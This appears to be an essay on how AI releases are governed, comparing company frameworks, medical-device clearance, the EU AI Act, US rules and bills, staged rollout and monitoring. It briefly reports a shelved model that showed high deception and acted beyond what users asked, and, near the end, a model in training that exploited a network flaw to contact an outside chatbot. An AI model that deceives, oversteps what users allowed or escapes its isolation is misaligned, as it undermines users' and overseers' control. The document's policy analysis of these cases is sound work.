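Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Since agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, that committee has had the power to halt a release. Anthropic's earlier policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the board, the power to request outside reviews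 of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust can use these powers to get better information, but not to veto a release.

Developers have now stopped releases. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users asked without checking with them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

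The companies gave something up in making these decisions, so the decisions are better evidence than a written policy that people inside a company can stop a release. In both cases the company set the standard and judged whether it had met it. OpenAI's decision became public when the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and outsiders can't count the cases in which a company overruled a worried employee, as happened with the GPT-4o update. Senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (lamplighter, 2026), welcomed OpenAI's decision to shelve the model but said that without mandatory standards "we're just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for legislation rather than defending that arrangement, and says the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers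 are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

### Four legal gates

Some laws and rules already set conditions for release. They differ in what someone must show, who sees it and who may refuse.

| Gate | What must be shown | To whom | Who may refuse before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical-device clearance | The device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | The FDA | The FDA |
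| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system meets the Act's requirements, including on testing | Often only the provider itself; an outside body for some systems | The outside body, where the law requires one |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency has tested the system and assessed its impact | Officials in the same agency | The agency |
| California's SB 53 | The developer has published its safety framework and a report on the model | The public | Nobody |

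Most AI medical devices reach the US market through FDA clearance. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, often without a clinical trial. The earlier device may have entered the market the same way. The FDA has a stricter route, premarket approval, for the riskiest devices.

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before sale, against metrics and thresholds that the provider chooses in advance. The provider must then complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses on the Act's list, such as scoring benefit claims, the provider does this assessment itself. Medical devices that already need an outside assessor still need one.

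Public bodies and some private companies will also have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. They will have to describe who could be harmed, how, and what they would do about it, and send the result to the authorities. For a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, this would have put the claimants' objections into an official document, but claimants would still have had no power to refuse. None of this applies yet, because the 2026 amendments moved the main duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

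In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for US government agencies' "high-impact" uses of AI, in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with a serious effect on someone's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to introduce testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not build the system has to review the assessment. Agencies should also seek feedback from users and the public and use it in their decisions, but only "where appropriate", which gives them a lot of discretion. An agency that can't meet a requirement must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer waives that requirement in writing.

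California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model when they release it, and tell the state about serious incidents. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, but it cannot stop a model's release. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach on the grounds that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait, so the law first makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. This is a good argument for a first law, but it depends on the state being able to check what companies disclose, and Ziosi also says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

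### Bills in Congress and resistance in London

The existing federal tests, under Executive Order 14409, are voluntary, but by December 2026 Congress was considering stronger measures. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of them enacted, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would be the nearest equivalent to the FDA's role. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to others.

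Britain's government has rejected mandatory testing for now. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports a public disagreement that December between Blaise Metreweli, head of the Secret Intelligence Service, and Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary. Metreweli called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before release, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Reynolds replied that developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so a British law could mainly cut Britain off from technology it needs, including for its security.

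Reynolds has a point about a medium-sized market acting alone. Meta withheld a model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. But the burden on developers depends on what the law requires. If it required only early access for Britain's AI Security Institute, a developer that already gives this would have little extra to do, while one that refuses would have to explain why. The government hopes to agree common safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027.

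### Is the approved system the one in use?

All these gates depend on others using the same system that people approved. That can stop being true if the developer changes the system or the world around it changes.

The second problem is drift, which affected the Epic sepsis model. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, hospitals filled with feverish patients unlike those the model had learned from. Across 24 US hospitals, daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled (1.43/0.65 = 2.2). The University of Michigan switched the model off that April. Nobody had altered the software, so a rule requiring a new review only after an update would not have triggered one.

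If regulators require a new application for every update, a company may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. But if they never require one, the approval soon refers to a product that no longer exists. Since 2022, US law has allowed a compromise for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start.

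A plan for the sepsis alarm might let the maker retrain it once a year on recent patients. The new version would have to catch at least 75% of cases in records that the developers had never seen, and at least one in three of its alerts would have to be correct. Otherwise the hospital would keep the old version. The plan would not cover using the alarm on children, because that would change the intended use.

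If such a plan allowed each version to catch up to two percentage points fewer cases than the last, an alarm that initially caught 80% of cases could catch only 70% after five updates without breaking the rule. A fixed minimum prevents this gradual decline, which Jean Feng and colleagues called "bio-creep" in 2021.

Change plans suit a device whose maker can foresee the changes. They are harder to write for a general-purpose model, which may gain abilities that nobody planned. OpenAI's framework instead lists events that call for a new review, such as further training that materially changes what a model can do, a riskier use of it in the company's systems, or a serious incident. The company also decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models.

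### Staged release

A developer can also limit the harm from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first. Suppose people ask a chatbot a million questions a day, and a new version doubles the rate of dangerous replies from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The developer needs two weeks to learn which replies were dangerous. In that time, the new version will give about 2,800 dangerous replies if everyone has it, but only about 28 if 1% of users do.

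The developer still has to notice the change. The old version would have given about 14 dangerous replies to the same group. If the developer stops the release at 22 or more, it would catch the doubling about nine times in ten, and would stop a version no worse than the old one about 3% of the time. At this stage, the developer would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, or one that affects only people outside the chosen group. A developer that starts with volunteers may therefore learn little about patients who are old, ill or new to chatbots.

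### Early recalls of medical devices

Recalls give some evidence of how well an approval process works. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Branden Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6%, had 182 recalls between them, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

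The study can't establish that trials would have prevented these recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and had more than 90% of the recalls. They may test less, or they may sell to more hospitals, so faults are more likely to be found. A recall can also be as minor as a software correction that takes an afternoon. The share of early recalls is somewhat inflated, because a device authorised in 2024 had not been on sale long enough to have a late one.

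The link is still plausible, because a silent trial or a small pilot could find the kind of fault that appears within months of normal use. Researchers could test the link by comparing devices with and without clinical validation that are of the same type and have similar sales.

### Approval first, or release and watch

Supporters of approval before release can point to thalidomide. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea, and it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence, and the drug never went on sale. About 17 American babies were affected, mostly through samples that doctors had handed out. In other countries, monitoring revealed the problem only after the drug had harmed thousands of families, and withdrawing it could not undo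 that harm.

Release also changes a developer's incentives. The developer needs good evidence to start earning money from the system, but once it is earning money, looking for faults can only reduce sales. The system also becomes harder to switch off each month, as hospitals and benefits offices retrain staff and drop their old way of working.

One argument for less demanding release requirements is that delay can harm people. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If a regulator had required statistical proof about deaths before allowing the cars on the road, most of those crashes would have happened, because that proof can only come from driving on the road. Nobody would have blamed the regulator, since no one can identify the people a delay injures, and officials who are criticized only for approving too early will tend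 to approve too late.

Supporters of lighter release requirements add that models change faster than regulators can study them. A strict approval process can also check the wrong thing. For example, a medical device can be cleared because it resembles an older one that nobody tested on patients. If developers had to pay for the harm they caused, as the SAFE AI Act proposes in some cases, they would have a reason to test well even if they didn't need a regulator's permission to release.

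The two sides disagree mostly about how soon harm becomes visible and how much of it can be undone by withdrawing the system. A car crash leaves a police report, and a company can take its cars off the road that evening. In that case, modest requirements before release, a small initial rollout and close monitoring seem better than years of waiting. A missed case of sepsis leaves no such record, so a hospital that relies on monitoring has to pay clinicians to review a random sample of the patients the alarm did not flag. If nobody funds that review, the system is released without monitoring for the cases it misses.

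Even a developer that monitors a model closely can be slow to stop it. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in its isolated network to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

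Such a switch works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Metreweli wants independent testing to include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The case for requiring approval before release is strongest for these models, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't take back copies people have already downloaded.
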